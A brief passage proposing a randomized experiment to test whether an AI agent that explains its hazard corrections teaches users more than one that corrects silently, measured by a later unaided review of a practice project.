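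Tool makers could test whether their safeguards teach users anything by randomly giving some users an agent that corrects a hazard silently and others one that explains the correction. Some weeks later, both groups would review a harmless practice project with the same kind of fault, without the agent's help. If the users who had seen explanations found the fault more often, the explanations would be worth the interruption. If neither group found it, the safeguard would have to stay on until users had learned about the hazard in some other way.
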